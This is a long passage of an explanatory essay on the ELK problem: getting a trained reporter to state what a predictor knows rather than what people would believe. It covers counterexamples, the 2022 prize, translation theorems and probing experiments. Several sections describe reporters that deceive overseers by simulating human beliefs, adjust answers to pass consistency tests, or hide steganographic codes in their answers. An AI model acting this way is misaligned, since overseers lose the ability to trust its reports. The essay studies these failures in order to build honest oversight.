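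As a made-up example, suppose there are five kinds of object and people's rules take 50,000 bits. If each object is a pattern of 1,000 cells, the direct translator needs one bit per cell, or 5,000 bits altogether, so a preference for simplicity favours it. If each pattern has 100,000 cells, the direct translator needs 500,000 bits. People's rules hardly change, because a larger object can move across the grid in the same simple way as a small one, so the human simulator is now ten times simpler than the direct translator.

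Christiano's posts earlier in 2021 had reached a similar problem from a different assumption. *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* is about a reporter that can borrow the predictor's model of people. The later report drops this assumption: a reporter could build its own model of people, and in a case like the large Game of Life patterns, this would still be simpler than translating. Preventing the reporter from borrowing the predictor's model would therefore not be enough. It would not solve the problem Christiano described in *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*, where the honest correspondence is more complicated than one that goes through the camera.

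A penalty on computation time has a similar weakness. The direct translator seems faster because it looks up an answer the predictor has already computed, while the human simulator has to infer one from the video. But if the predictor has ten trillion variables, even a simple calculation that uses many of them could take longer than simulating a person.

The builder can reply that a larger predictor does more of the reasoning that the direct translator can reuse, so the translator's advantage might grow too. Trainers would need examples that are hard to work out from the video but easy for someone who knows what happened. It is unclear whether they could find enough. An encrypted message, for example, might be too hard for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less discouraging than the earlier ones and can't rule out a training set that would overcome it.

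### Stopping before the theft

The builder can also penalise a reporter for using variables that the predictor computes late. Suppose the predictor works through events in order. A robber tampers with the camera at minute 2 and takes the diamond at minute 10, and the video ends at minute 30. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor reaches minute 10. The human simulator seems to need all 30 minutes, in case a fake screen in front of the camera tears and reveals the theft. If the penalty counts all the computation behind the variables each reporter reads, training should favour the direct translator.

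The breaker responds by proposing a reporter that uses a shortcut. It answers yes as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will stay in the room or that people will believe it has stayed there. If the robber is skilled enough to leave no clue, the second condition holds from minute 2, so the reporter can answer yes eight minutes before the diamond is stolen. If this shortcut saves any time on the training examples, training may favour it.

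The builder could also penalise a human simulator for working with many different predictors, which it would do because it needs only the actions and the video. A direct translator fits one particular predictor. For example, it might decide whether the diamond is in the room by comparing the predictor's 38th and 187th variables, which would produce nonsense with a different predictor. But a human simulator could avoid the penalty by first checking that it has the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers if it doesn't. This check requires a description of the predictor, which might be short. For example, a model of a trillion atoms can consist of a few laws applied a trillion times.

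### Answers that are too neatly related

The last kind of penalty compares a reporter's answers across many situations. The report's example is a robber who will steal the diamond unless the vault stops him. Some of the vault's action sequences repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory, which looks harmless but often corrupts the camera. For these sequences, the predictor correctly predicts a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault stops the robber, so the video shows a safe diamond about half the time.

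A person who doesn't understand the trick gives each of these explanations a 1% chance beforehand, so they consider them equally likely when the diamond looks safe. Averaged over situations, the human simulator reports a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance that the vault stopped the robber, but almost no chance of both. If the two were independent, both would happen about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports them as independent because they are independent in the predictor's model. Trainers could therefore penalise reporters whose answers show a suspicious negative correlation between the two.

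The breaker replies with a reporter that predicts the test and adjusts its answers to remove the pattern. This reporter must identify where people's probabilities are wrong. It might be able to do so with a model only twice the size of the human one, even though the task seems to require running the predictor many times. If the predictor is a trillion times the size of the human model, this would take far less computation than translating. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might still give honest reporters a large advantage.

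In 2021, the Alignment Research Center was most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent with each other. A direct translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's model is, whereas a human simulator has to search for a consistent story. The center couldn't yet define what counts as a reason for consistency, and the question became part of its later work on heuristic arguments.

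### The 2022 prize

The Alignment Research Center invited other people to play the builder in early 2022. In the first round, it evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. It received 197 proposals in all, and gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000.

*ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the winners, groups about 90% of the submissions by the counterexamples that apply to them. Most submissions explored approaches that the organisation had also considered, and it had not expected so many to be alike. Sam Marks proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous, meaning that a small enough change in its input can't make its answer jump. A larger group proposed training the reporter to be useful to another AI system.

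One proposal in that group was *ELK contest submission: route understanding through the human ontology*, by Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar. It splits the system into one part that watches the vault and answers questions about it, and a second part that must predict the video using only those answers. A human simulator would answer that the diamond is safe when it isn't, so the second part would lack information it needs. A direct translator would pass on everything about the situation that human concepts can express. Honest answers should therefore lead to better predictions, at least if training includes situations that require more than human understanding.

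The counterexample is *steganography*, hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. Suppose a person would find 1,024 stories about the vault equally believable. The first part could use its choice of story as a code to send the second part 10 bits of information (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The video predictions would improve while the answers remained false.

The Alignment Research Center accepted that encoding information this way might be impractical, and it awarded prizes to these proposals because the counterexample requires an additional pessimistic assumption. One entry, *ELK sub – note-taking in internal rollouts*, suggests training several systems with this kind of strategy and expects them all to settle on the ordinary human meanings of the answers. This would help if each system would otherwise use a different private code, but it would help less if similar training tended to produce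 similar codes.

### Flint's argument from easy cases

Alex Flint asked in 2022 what would follow if one of these strategies succeeded. He considers a yes-or-no question and an *easy set* of cases that people can answer perfectly. An *automated ontology identifier* produces a reporter from labelled cases in the easy set and a predictor whose internal calculations contain something close to the answer. The reporter must never output yes when the true answer is no, and it must output yes in at least one case outside the easy set. It may wrongly output no any number of times.

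Flint shows that these two requirements, though they seem modest, allow the process to repeat. If the reporter's answer in a new case is yes, it must be correct, so people can add that case to their training data. They can then train another predictor, perhaps with different sensors, and use the identifier again to get at least one more case. If they can always find a suitable predictor, the process can stop only when it has answered every case correctly. Flint doesn't prove that it would ever reach that point.

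Flint finds this conclusion implausible because extending a concept to unfamiliar cases depends on what people want it for. He describes a paragliding event where the organisers treated licensed and unlicensed pilots differently. When a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence, the organisers had to decide how to treat this pilot, and the decision depended on their purposes as well as on the facts. The labels in the easy set cover only plain facts, so Flint asks how a reporter could learn those purposes from them.

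Flint argues that a reporter would also need to know what people value in order to stop when a case becomes too unfamiliar. In the discussion of his argument, he imagines surgery that turns a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would look healthy but starve, because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. The same change would do no harm to a diamond, and the reporter would have to know that it matters for the dog but not for the diamond. Flint concludes that no method can provide both of his guarantees using a finite set of labels from a narrow range of cases, though he says he has no formal proof.

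One reader replied that Flint had changed the set of cases partway through the argument. He starts with questions that have a definite answer, but the implausible extrapolation involves cases where the question's meaning is unclear. A second reader suggested that a reporter could call such cases ambiguous, and that a planner could still find plans under which the diamond is clearly safe. This fits the limited aim of Christiano and colleagues, who argue that if it becomes unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. The mirror-image dog is harder to dismiss, because the question "Will it be able to eat?" has a definite answer, as Flint admits, but someone has to think of asking it.

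Another reader pointed out that the process could make endless progress without learning anything important. In Flint's second example, a reporter decides whether a Hungarian essay is about astrology. Suppose it can handle simple essays of up to 100,000 characters. It could then handle a slightly longer one by removing a blank space from the end. Each round would add essays with one more blank space, and the reporter would never learn to recognise a difficult essay about astrology. Flint agreed that the guarantee might have to require solving a fixed share of the remaining cases.

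Mistakes would also build up. One reader considered 20 switches, which have about a million combinations, half of them safe. If the process adds one safe combination at a time and makes a mistake once in 1,024 additions, the chance that it finishes without a mistake is less than one in 10²²². Flint suggested accepting a new case only when several reporters with different sensors all output yes, but another reader replied that the reporters might all make the same mistake.

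Other readers objected that repetition can't extract more information from the labels than they contain. Flint accepted this but said that nobody knows how much the labels contain, and that the repeated steps might just be a slow way of making one large inference. When somebody argued that two possible worlds could share the same easy labels and differ in a hard case, he answered that the same argument would rule out learning to tell cats from dogs.

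Flint's argument is strongest against the claim that a reporter will never wrongly say yes, and weaker against the claim that it will usually be right. The argument also relies on the strong assumption that a suitable predictor can be found at every step. Flint adds that even a formal proof would not rule out finding human concepts in a model by studying it piece by piece.

### From the worst case to ordinary training

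A strategy with a counterexample may still work, but only because of something it doesn't control, such as how the predictor happens to represent diamonds. The Alignment Research Center says in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that situations like those in its counterexamples "may or may not come up in practice".

Some of the assumptions are much less realistic than others. No real network is a tidy Bayes net, though Christiano and colleagues expect real networks to do something similar some of the time and doubt that their messiness would make honest reporters easier to train. The messiness might delay the problem, however. They suggest that a method that worked for a tidy model with up to a billion parameters might work for a messy one with up to a trillion. A predictor whose concepts take longer to describe than a whole model of human reasoning is even more speculative. Incorrect labels, by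 contrast, occur in almost every large dataset, and they favour the human simulator even when there is no mismatch between ontologies.

Christiano and colleagues accept that training on easy questions might produce honest answers to hard ones, even in very capable systems. When two reporters fit the labels equally well, only experiments can show which one a training method tends to find. Researchers have since run such experiments on language models. In 2021 Christiano estimated a roughly 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

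If they had to use a powerful system with little preparation, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. Suppose each of five reporters has a 20% chance of being a direct translator. If these chances were independent, there would be a 67% chance that at least one was a direct translator. If all five learned from labels with the same mistakes, that chance could be close to 20%. The rule would also stop working if training rewarded reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with each other. An alarm would then no longer be a sign that a reporter had read something in the predictor that people could not see.

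## Theorems on when one world model can be translated into another

In the builder-breaker game, the breaker may choose any predictor, including one with no variable for a diamond. Translation theorems narrow this choice by stating conditions under which two models must share certain variables, values or probabilities. The bribe in Alice's office is a useful test of these theorems, although the researchers who proved them had other examples in mind.

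### Variables that every good model must contain

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions but may explain them differently. Suppose the agents are a person and an AI system that give the same probability to every combination of two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each also uses a *latent variable*, a quantity that helps explain the observations but isn't one of them. The person's is L and the AI system's is K. Wentworth and Lorell ask when the person can be certain that L is a function of K, whatever K turns out to be.

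Wentworth and Lorell assume that both latent variables satisfy *mediation*, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent variable is known. They prove that the person has the guarantee if and only if the person's variable, L, also satisfies *redundancy*, which means that L can be worked out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. They call a variable that satisfies both conditions a *natural latent*.

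Suppose a box contains two types of coin, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Somebody draws a coin and tosses it 100 times in the morning and 100 times in the afternoon. Once you know the type, the morning's results don't help you predict the afternoon's. You can also infer the type almost perfectly from either batch, since the 90% coin would give 50 heads or fewer less than once in 10²⁰ batches. So the type is a natural latent, apart from a tiny error. An AI system might have no concept of coin types and store the full list of morning results instead, but any variable that explains why the two batches are alike must determine the type.

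The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. By redundancy, L equals a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂. Given any value of K, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so these two functions are independent too. Since they are also always equal, they must be constant for that value of K, so each value of K determines a single value of L. For the other direction, the AI system can use X₁ itself as K, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. L must then be a function of X₁. The same argument applies to X₂, which gives redundancy.

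Most real examples meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. If the error in mediation is ε₁ and the error in redundancy is ε₂, then K leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about L. Their example is a coin whose bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, tossed in two batches of 1,000. K is the bias, and L is the side that comes up more often in a batch. The batches are independent given the bias, so ε₁ is zero. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority side in the first, mostly because some coins are almost fair, so ε₂ is 0.058. The bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side.

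Temperature is another of their examples. Any moderately large portion of a gas in equilibrium gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and the detailed states of two well-separated portions are roughly independent once you know the temperature. This may help explain why temperature has such a simple bridging rule. But many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂ and X₁ and X₂ are independent once you know that shared value.

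### Whether a concealed bribe qualifies

Suppose X₁ is the rating Alice gives her employer and X₂ is her answer to a later survey. The bribe affects both, but neither reveals it, because people who like the office also give it a 9. Redundancy therefore fails. This is to be expected with a concealed bribe, because if her rating alone revealed it, the employer could find it without looking inside the simulator.

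Suppose the employer chooses different observations, such as the contents of Alice's desk drawer and the colleague's diary, and each would be enough to establish that a bribe took place. Any variable that fully explains why the drawer and the diary agree must then determine whether there was a bribe. The proof that K determines L uses only the redundancy of L, so the bribe itself doesn't have to fully explain the agreement. The employer doesn't have to look at either the drawer or the diary, but must make the same predictions about them as the simulator. The theorem therefore applies to a bribe that two separate investigations would each uncover, but gives no guarantee about one that would leave only one clear trace, or none.

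The approximate version is also weak for rare events. If one plan in 1,000 contains a bribe, the total uncertainty about whether a plan contains one is only 0.011 bits, a fifth of the redundancy error in the coin example. A system with no representation of bribery could therefore satisfy the approximate guarantee and miss every bribe. The guarantee would be more informative if applied to the plans that a large search selects, since many of those contain bribes and the uncertainty could be as high as one bit. But it would then require the employer's and the simulator's predictions about those plans to agree.

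Even when the theorem applies, it proves only that a translating function exists, and the employer still has to find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the two agents would have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. They also expect many trained systems to represent natural latents, because a system that can pass on only a little information should tend to keep the smallest variable that links its observations. This prediction is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

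### Identifying hidden causes by changing them

Causal representation learning aims to recover hidden causes, and the relations between them, from data that mix them together. *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) points out that this requires extra information about how the data arose, even in the simple case where the hidden causes are independent.

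Suppose Z₁ and Z₂ are independent hidden causes, each normally distributed with variance 1, and two sensors record different mixtures of them. The quantities (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2 and (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2 are also independent and normally distributed with variance 1, so we cannot tell from any amount of sensor data which pair contains the real causes. Now suppose an intervention raises the variance of Z₁ to 4 and leaves Z₂ unchanged. The other two quantities now both have variance 2.5 and are no longer independent. If we know that the intervention changed only one cause, we can rule out that pair as the real causes.

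*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) proves a much more general result. It assumes nothing about the mathematical form of the causal relations or the mixing, but it requires *perfect* interventions, which set a variable without regard to its usual causes. With two hidden variables, ordinary data and one perfect intervention on each variable are enough, apart from some special cases. With any number of variables, two different perfect interventions on each are enough. Neither case requires knowing which variable each intervention changed.

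The result can't determine the variables' names or units. Since the mixing is unknown, we could swap the names of two variables or double the scale of one, then adjust the mixing so that the data stay the same.

To use this result in the office, experimenters would have to assign payments at random, for example by paying 50% of staff for good ratings in one trial and 10% in another. They would also need two such trials for every other hidden variable, including moods and friendships. If they recorded which trials involved payments, they could attach the word "payment" to the variable that changed. But someone who takes money as part of an experiment hasn't agreed to mislead anybody, so this variable might not be the one that matters in a real bribe.

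Less thorough interventions give weaker results. If management warned staff about bribery, payments might fall, but the people who still paid would have their usual motives. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) shows that imperfect interventions can leave each recovered variable mixed with a few others. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024) finds that the mixture may include the variable's own causes when interventions are *soft*, meaning they change how a variable responds to its causes without cutting it off from them. A recovered "bribe" variable might then combine the payment with the colleague's eagerness for a good survey.

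### Learning values from mistaken feedback

An overseer might be able to score a bribe correctly without locating it in the model. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study how to infer what a person values when the person misunderstands what an AI system has done. They describe each outcome by the strengths of its *features*, the properties the person cares about. The outcome's value is the sum of these strengths, each multiplied by a fixed weight. The person's feedback applies the same weights to the strengths the person believes are present.

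Suppose first that we know both the real and the believed strengths. In one of their examples, a child scores four stories:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Subtracting the fourth score from three times the second leaves only the weight for moral lessons, which is 3 − 4 = −1. The other weights are then 2 for a non-linear plot, 1 for scariness and −2 for rule-breaking. We can now score any story whose features we know. Lang and Forré call a case like this *complete*, because the feedback determines the value of every possible outcome.

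In their incomplete example, a person evaluates four pieces of code and believes that none has a security vulnerability, although one does. The weight for vulnerabilities therefore never affects the feedback, so a weight of +10 would fit the feedback as well as −10. An AI system trained with the +10 weight would try to write insecure code.

The *ambiguity* is the set of all differences in value that the feedback does not rule out. Lang and Forré prove that it equals Λ(ker ℰ ∩ 𝒱), where ℰ converts weights into feedback and Λ converts weights into the values of outcomes. The kernel ker ℰ contains every change to the weights that leaves the feedback the same, and 𝒱 contains every set of weights considered possible in advance. The proof relies on everything being linear. Any two sets of weights that fit the feedback differ by a change that has no effect on it, and adding such a change to the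 true weights gives another set that fits.

One more piece of code removes the ambiguity if the person notices a vulnerability in it. The person still misjudges the earlier piece, but we know about that mistake and can allow for it. Prior knowledge can also help. In another example, a person watches a robot hand and a button from below and can't distinguish some scenes from their mirror images, so the feedback can't show whether the person would value pressing the button differently in the two. If we know that people don't care about the difference, the ambiguity disappears. Such knowledge wouldn't help with bribes, because an honest 9 and a bought one may look identical but have different values.

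In the office example, suppose the employer values an outcome at Alice's satisfaction, minus 2 if somebody bribed her. Plan A is worth 7. Plan B, with a satisfaction of 3 and a bribe, is worth 1. But the employer believes that Plan B leads to a satisfaction of 9 without a bribe, and so rates it 9. If the employer never believes that a bribe occurred, the feedback can't reveal the penalty of 2. One case where the employer does believe it would be enough, even if the belief is false, because the feedback depends only on what the employer believes.

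### Covering a person's features with a network's

This calculation assumes somebody already knows that plan B involves a bribe. Lang and Forré therefore look for a substitute set of features that nobody has to understand. One belief model *covers* another if, for every set of weights the second allows, the first has weights that give every outcome the same value and produce the same feedback. This holds if some linear function, which nobody has to know, translates the first model's features into the person's, both for what really happens and for what the person believes. If the covering model is also complete, any of its weights that match the feedback give the correct values.

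Lang and Forré propose using the activations of a *foundation model*, a large network trained for general use. As a made-up example, suppose the network represents two quantities that nobody can interpret, u and v. In fact, u is satisfaction plus 1 if there is a bribe, and v is satisfaction minus 1 if there is a bribe. Plan C is a case with a satisfaction of 5 in which the employer discovers the payment:

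| Plan | u and v for what happens | u and v for what the employer believes | Employer's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7 | 7, 7 | 7 |
| B | 4, 2 | 9, 9 | 9 |
| C | 6, 4 | 6, 4 | 3 |

Fitting the ratings to the believed values gives weights of −0.5 for u and 1.5 for v, which match all three ratings. Applied to what really happens under plan B, these weights give the correct value, −2 + 3 = 1, without anyone having to find the bribe in the network. If a trainer instead fitted the ratings of plans A and B to what really happens, the weights would be 3.5 and −2.5, and a bribe would add 6 points to an outcome's value.

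The column for the employer's beliefs is the difficult part. The network's representation of those beliefs has to include the employer's mistakes, so the method needs something like a human simulator, though it treats the simulator's output as what the employer believes and not as the truth. Lang and Forré suggest three ways to get one. If the employer lacks only information, they would show the network only what the employer saw. They might also prompt or fine-tune the network to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. They describe this as the most speculative part of their proposal.

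This could go wrong if a capable network, given only a rating of 9 from an unheated office, represents a bribe as likely when the employer doesn't suspect one. The fit would then connect the employer's high rating with bribery, which is the mistake the method is supposed to prevent. The beliefs also have to vary enough to determine a weight for every direction in the network's activations that is needed to represent real outcomes. If nobody ever noticed or suspected a certain kind of bribe, its weight would be undetermined.

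The theory also assumes that the translation is exact and linear and that values are additive. Lang and Forré leave approximate and non-linear versions to future work. This gap is significant because a planner that searches enough plans may find one where a small translation error makes the score too high.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

An agent's choices can reveal its environment's *transition probabilities*, the chances that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for environments with a finite number of states, where the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. Each of the agent's goals is a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The *depth*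 of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

The agent has to be competent but not perfect. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. This is a limit on its *regret*, or how far it falls short of the best agent. If P is the real probability of a transition, the agent's choices then determine an estimate of P with an error of at most

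√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The estimate becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals. The agent's architecture and training don't matter, and nobody has to look at its activations.

The procedure is to offer the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, which opens 70% of the time. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can turn left first, in which case the door must then open at most k times in 100 pushes, or turn right first, in which case the door must then open more than k times. Its first move shows which bet it has chosen.

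A good agent turns right when k is 20 and left when k is 90. A perfect agent switches at k = 70, the median number of successes, so we can estimate the probability as 70/100. If the agent achieves only half the best possible chance of success, the switch can come anywhere from 68 to 72. We can repeat this for every state, action and result.

Richens and colleagues construct an agent that pursues only immediate results and chooses optimally whatever the transition probabilities are, so its behaviour carries no information about them.

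They also tested the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful limit on the error. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests the assumption about competence is stricter than necessary, at least in a small environment.

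### A list of transitions without names

Richens and colleagues suggest that their result could help overseers whose agents understand an environment better than they do. It would help the overseers predict what happens next, but they would also need to know what the predicted states mean. Suppose the procedure shows that action 12 in state 408 of the office leads to state 977 with a probability of 0.7. The employer can't tell from this whether Alice has taken a bribe in state 977. The procedure takes the list of states as given and estimates the probabilities of moving between them. If each state is an arrangement of atoms, the employer gets another copy of the office simulator.

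The employer could try to give the agent a goal that mentions the bribe, such as "bring about a state in which somebody has bribed Alice". The agent would have to understand this goal as the employer does and pursue it competently, even when the bribe is well hidden. Nobody could confirm that it had done so without another way to detect hidden bribes.

Rare events are a problem here too. If an action leads to a bribe once in 1,000 attempts, the median number of bribes in 100 attempts is zero, so a perfect agent would make the same bets as if bribes never happened. The median would reach one only at about 700 attempts.

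Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent that can't see the whole state would have to learn about hidden variables. They also make no claim about what the agent knows. Their procedure recovers the environment's real transition probabilities. An agent might represent these accurately but use them badly, and then its choices would reveal less of what it knows than its activations would.

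### What each theorem assumes

| Result | Main assumptions | What it establishes | What the employer would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth and Lorell | Both agents make the same predictions about two observations. Each agent's variable explains the link between them. Each observation alone reveals the person's variable. | The person's variable is a function of the other agent's. | Two observations that would each reveal the bribe, and a way to find the function |
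| *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* | There are two different perfect interventions on every hidden variable. | The data identify the variables, but not their names or units. | Staged bribes that resemble real ones, and interventions on everything else |
| Lang and Forré | Values add up across features. A network's features translate linearly into the person's, for both facts and beliefs. The beliefs are varied enough. | The feedback fixes the value of every outcome. | A representation of the employer's mistaken beliefs in the network's features |
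| Richens and colleagues | The environment is finite and fully visible. The agent is competent at many long goals. | The agent's choices determine the transition probabilities. | A description of the states in human terms |

Some of these assumptions are much easier to check than others. Experimenters can measure how often an agent achieves its goals, and they can compare two models' predictions with what happens. They can also test a linear translation on bribes that somebody has discovered, but in an ordinary office they can't test it on undiscovered ones.

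## Experiments on models of games and physics

Othello is often used to test whether people can translate a network's internal state, because a short program can compute the true board position from the list of moves. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

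### Black and white, mine and yours

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 20 million random legal games of Othello. The network received each game only as a list of the squares played and learned to predict the next one. Its training data didn't describe the board, the colours of the discs or the rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The network hadn't just memorised games, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it and trained the network again.

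Li and colleagues then looked for the board inside the network using *probes*, small classifiers that learn to predict a property from a network's activations. The probes classified each square as black, white or empty. A *linear* probe scores each option with a weighted sum of the activations and picks the highest. The best linear probes were wrong about 20.4% of squares, not much better than 26.7% on an untrained network. A non-linear probe, with one extra layer, was wrong about only 1.7%. The same kind of probe was wrong about 25% of squares on the untrained network, so it was probably reading the position from the trained network's activations rather than computing it itself. They concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

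Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels. Instead of asking whether a disc was black or white, they asked whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). They used the same network and got these results:

| Method | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the usual contents of the square at that stage | Black, white, empty | 61.8% |
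| Linear probe | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear probe | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The 75.0% is lower than the 79.6% that Li and colleagues' error rate implies, so comparing figures within the table is safer than comparing them between the two papers. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same figures for the new labels, rising from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last. A linear probe worked even on a network with only one layer.

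A little algebra shows why the old labels failed. Let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". The disc is black when t × m = 1 and white when t × m = −1. Suppose the activations contain t and m but nothing else that helps with colour. A linear probe then needs weights a, b and c that make at + bm + c positive for black discs and negative for white ones. In the two black cases, t and m are both 1 or both −1, so the two sums add up to 2c, and c must be positive. The sums for the two white cases also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. No weights can satisfy both conditions. The probe can still recognise empty squares and get some of the others right by chance, which is presumably how it reached 75%.

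The linear probe for black and white was a wrong bridging rule, since the network did represent the position but encoded each disc as "mine" or "yours". An overseer with only that rule would have concluded that the network barely tracked the board. The correct rule is hardly any longer. It reads whether the disc is "mine" or "yours", then uses whose turn it is to work out whether the disc is black or white.

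Several things made this mismatch easy to fix. The new labels can be guessed from the rules of Othello, because whether a move is legal depends on which discs are the player's own. Converting between the old and new labels for an occupied square takes one bit of information, whose turn it is, which anyone can get by following the moves. Once somebody had thought of the new labels, a program could produce millions of correctly labeled examples to test them. An employer looking for a network's representation of a bribe would have none of these advantages.

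### Changing the board inside the network

An accurate probe might read information that the network never uses. To test this, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe gave a different answer for one square, then checked whether the network's predictions fitted the altered board. Nanda and colleagues did the same more simply by adding a fixed vector to the activations in each layer to shift the network's representation of a square from "yours" towards "mine".

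They took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the altered board, and counted each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. With the activations unchanged, the average was 2.72 errors per position. Adding the "mine" direction reduced this to 0.10, slightly better than the 0.12 with Li and colleagues' method. This is good evidence that the network uses the position to choose its predictions, and stronger evidence than most probing studies provide.

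Nanda and colleagues checked which layer of the network first contained the correct board and which first contained the correct set of legal moves. From about move 30, halfway through the game, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. They suggest that the network may have a simpler method for late positions, when an empty square is more likely to be a legal move. Altering the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in these positions, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network seems to have more than one way to reach the same answer. An overseer who had found the board representation might reasonably stop looking and miss the other method.

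### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Flint's story about a world without Newtonian mechanics assumed that a network trained on planetary positions had in some sense discovered Newton's laws. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the star and planets every week or every six months. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions in solar systems it had not seen. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position.

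To find out whether the network had also learned Newtonian mechanics, Vafa and colleagues devised an *inductive bias probe*. It doesn't read the activations. It tests what the network tends to assume when it has to learn something new from a few examples, in four steps:

1. Choose a candidate description of the state. For an orbit, this is the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Invent small tasks whose answers depend only on that state. Vafa and colleagues made 100 tasks with 100 examples each, in which the answer was a weighted sum of the numbers describing the state.
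3. Train a separate copy of the network on each task.
4. Give all the copies the same new inputs and see which inputs they treat alike.

Many functions could fit 100 examples, so a new input has no single correct answer. But if the network works from the Newtonian state, any given copy should give nearly the same answer for two inputs with nearly the same state. Vafa and colleagues compared the copies with an *oracle*, a simple model that received the true state. The network did badly, often giving similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

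They also trained the network further to output the gravitational force between the Sun and each planet in our solar system. In Newtonian mechanics, this force is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They gave the network the correct force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the other points were poor.

In a larger version, the network learned to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated solar systems. Vafa and colleagues then used *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. They did this for five samples and got five different laws. In one, the force is proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and in another, to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five don't include distance. They repeated the search on predictions from an oracle,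 which used the two labelled examples with the most similar true states, and the search found the correct law every time.

The five formulas probably don't describe anything the network computes. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and getting a different, strange one each time suggests that the predictions don't follow a simple law.

### Whether the test was fair

A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass if the star is much heavier, so the strength of the force can't be worked out from these positions alone. This could be a problem for the experiment, but it doesn't explain the result for our own solar system, because Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1. The masses then cancel out, leaving only the direction of the star and the inverse-square rule. In the larger test, they gave the network the correct force at two moments in each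 test orbit, so it only had to work out how the force changed with distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. The recovered law was then m₁/eʳ, which is simple but wrong.

A better objection is that the network did not need to learn about forces to predict the orbits. Vafa and colleagues generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on an ellipse at any time. A network could predict them using only the geometry of ellipses, as Kepler did decades before Newton explained them. The commenter who doubted that Flint's network would have found Newton's laws made nearly the same point, and the experiment supports it.

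Vafa and colleagues also mention that Lemos and colleagues had earlier recovered Newton's law of gravity from a network trained on orbits, but with Newton's laws of motion built into the network's design. Evidently, designers who already know most of a theory can use a network to find the rest. This would be useful in physics but is not much help where people have no theory.

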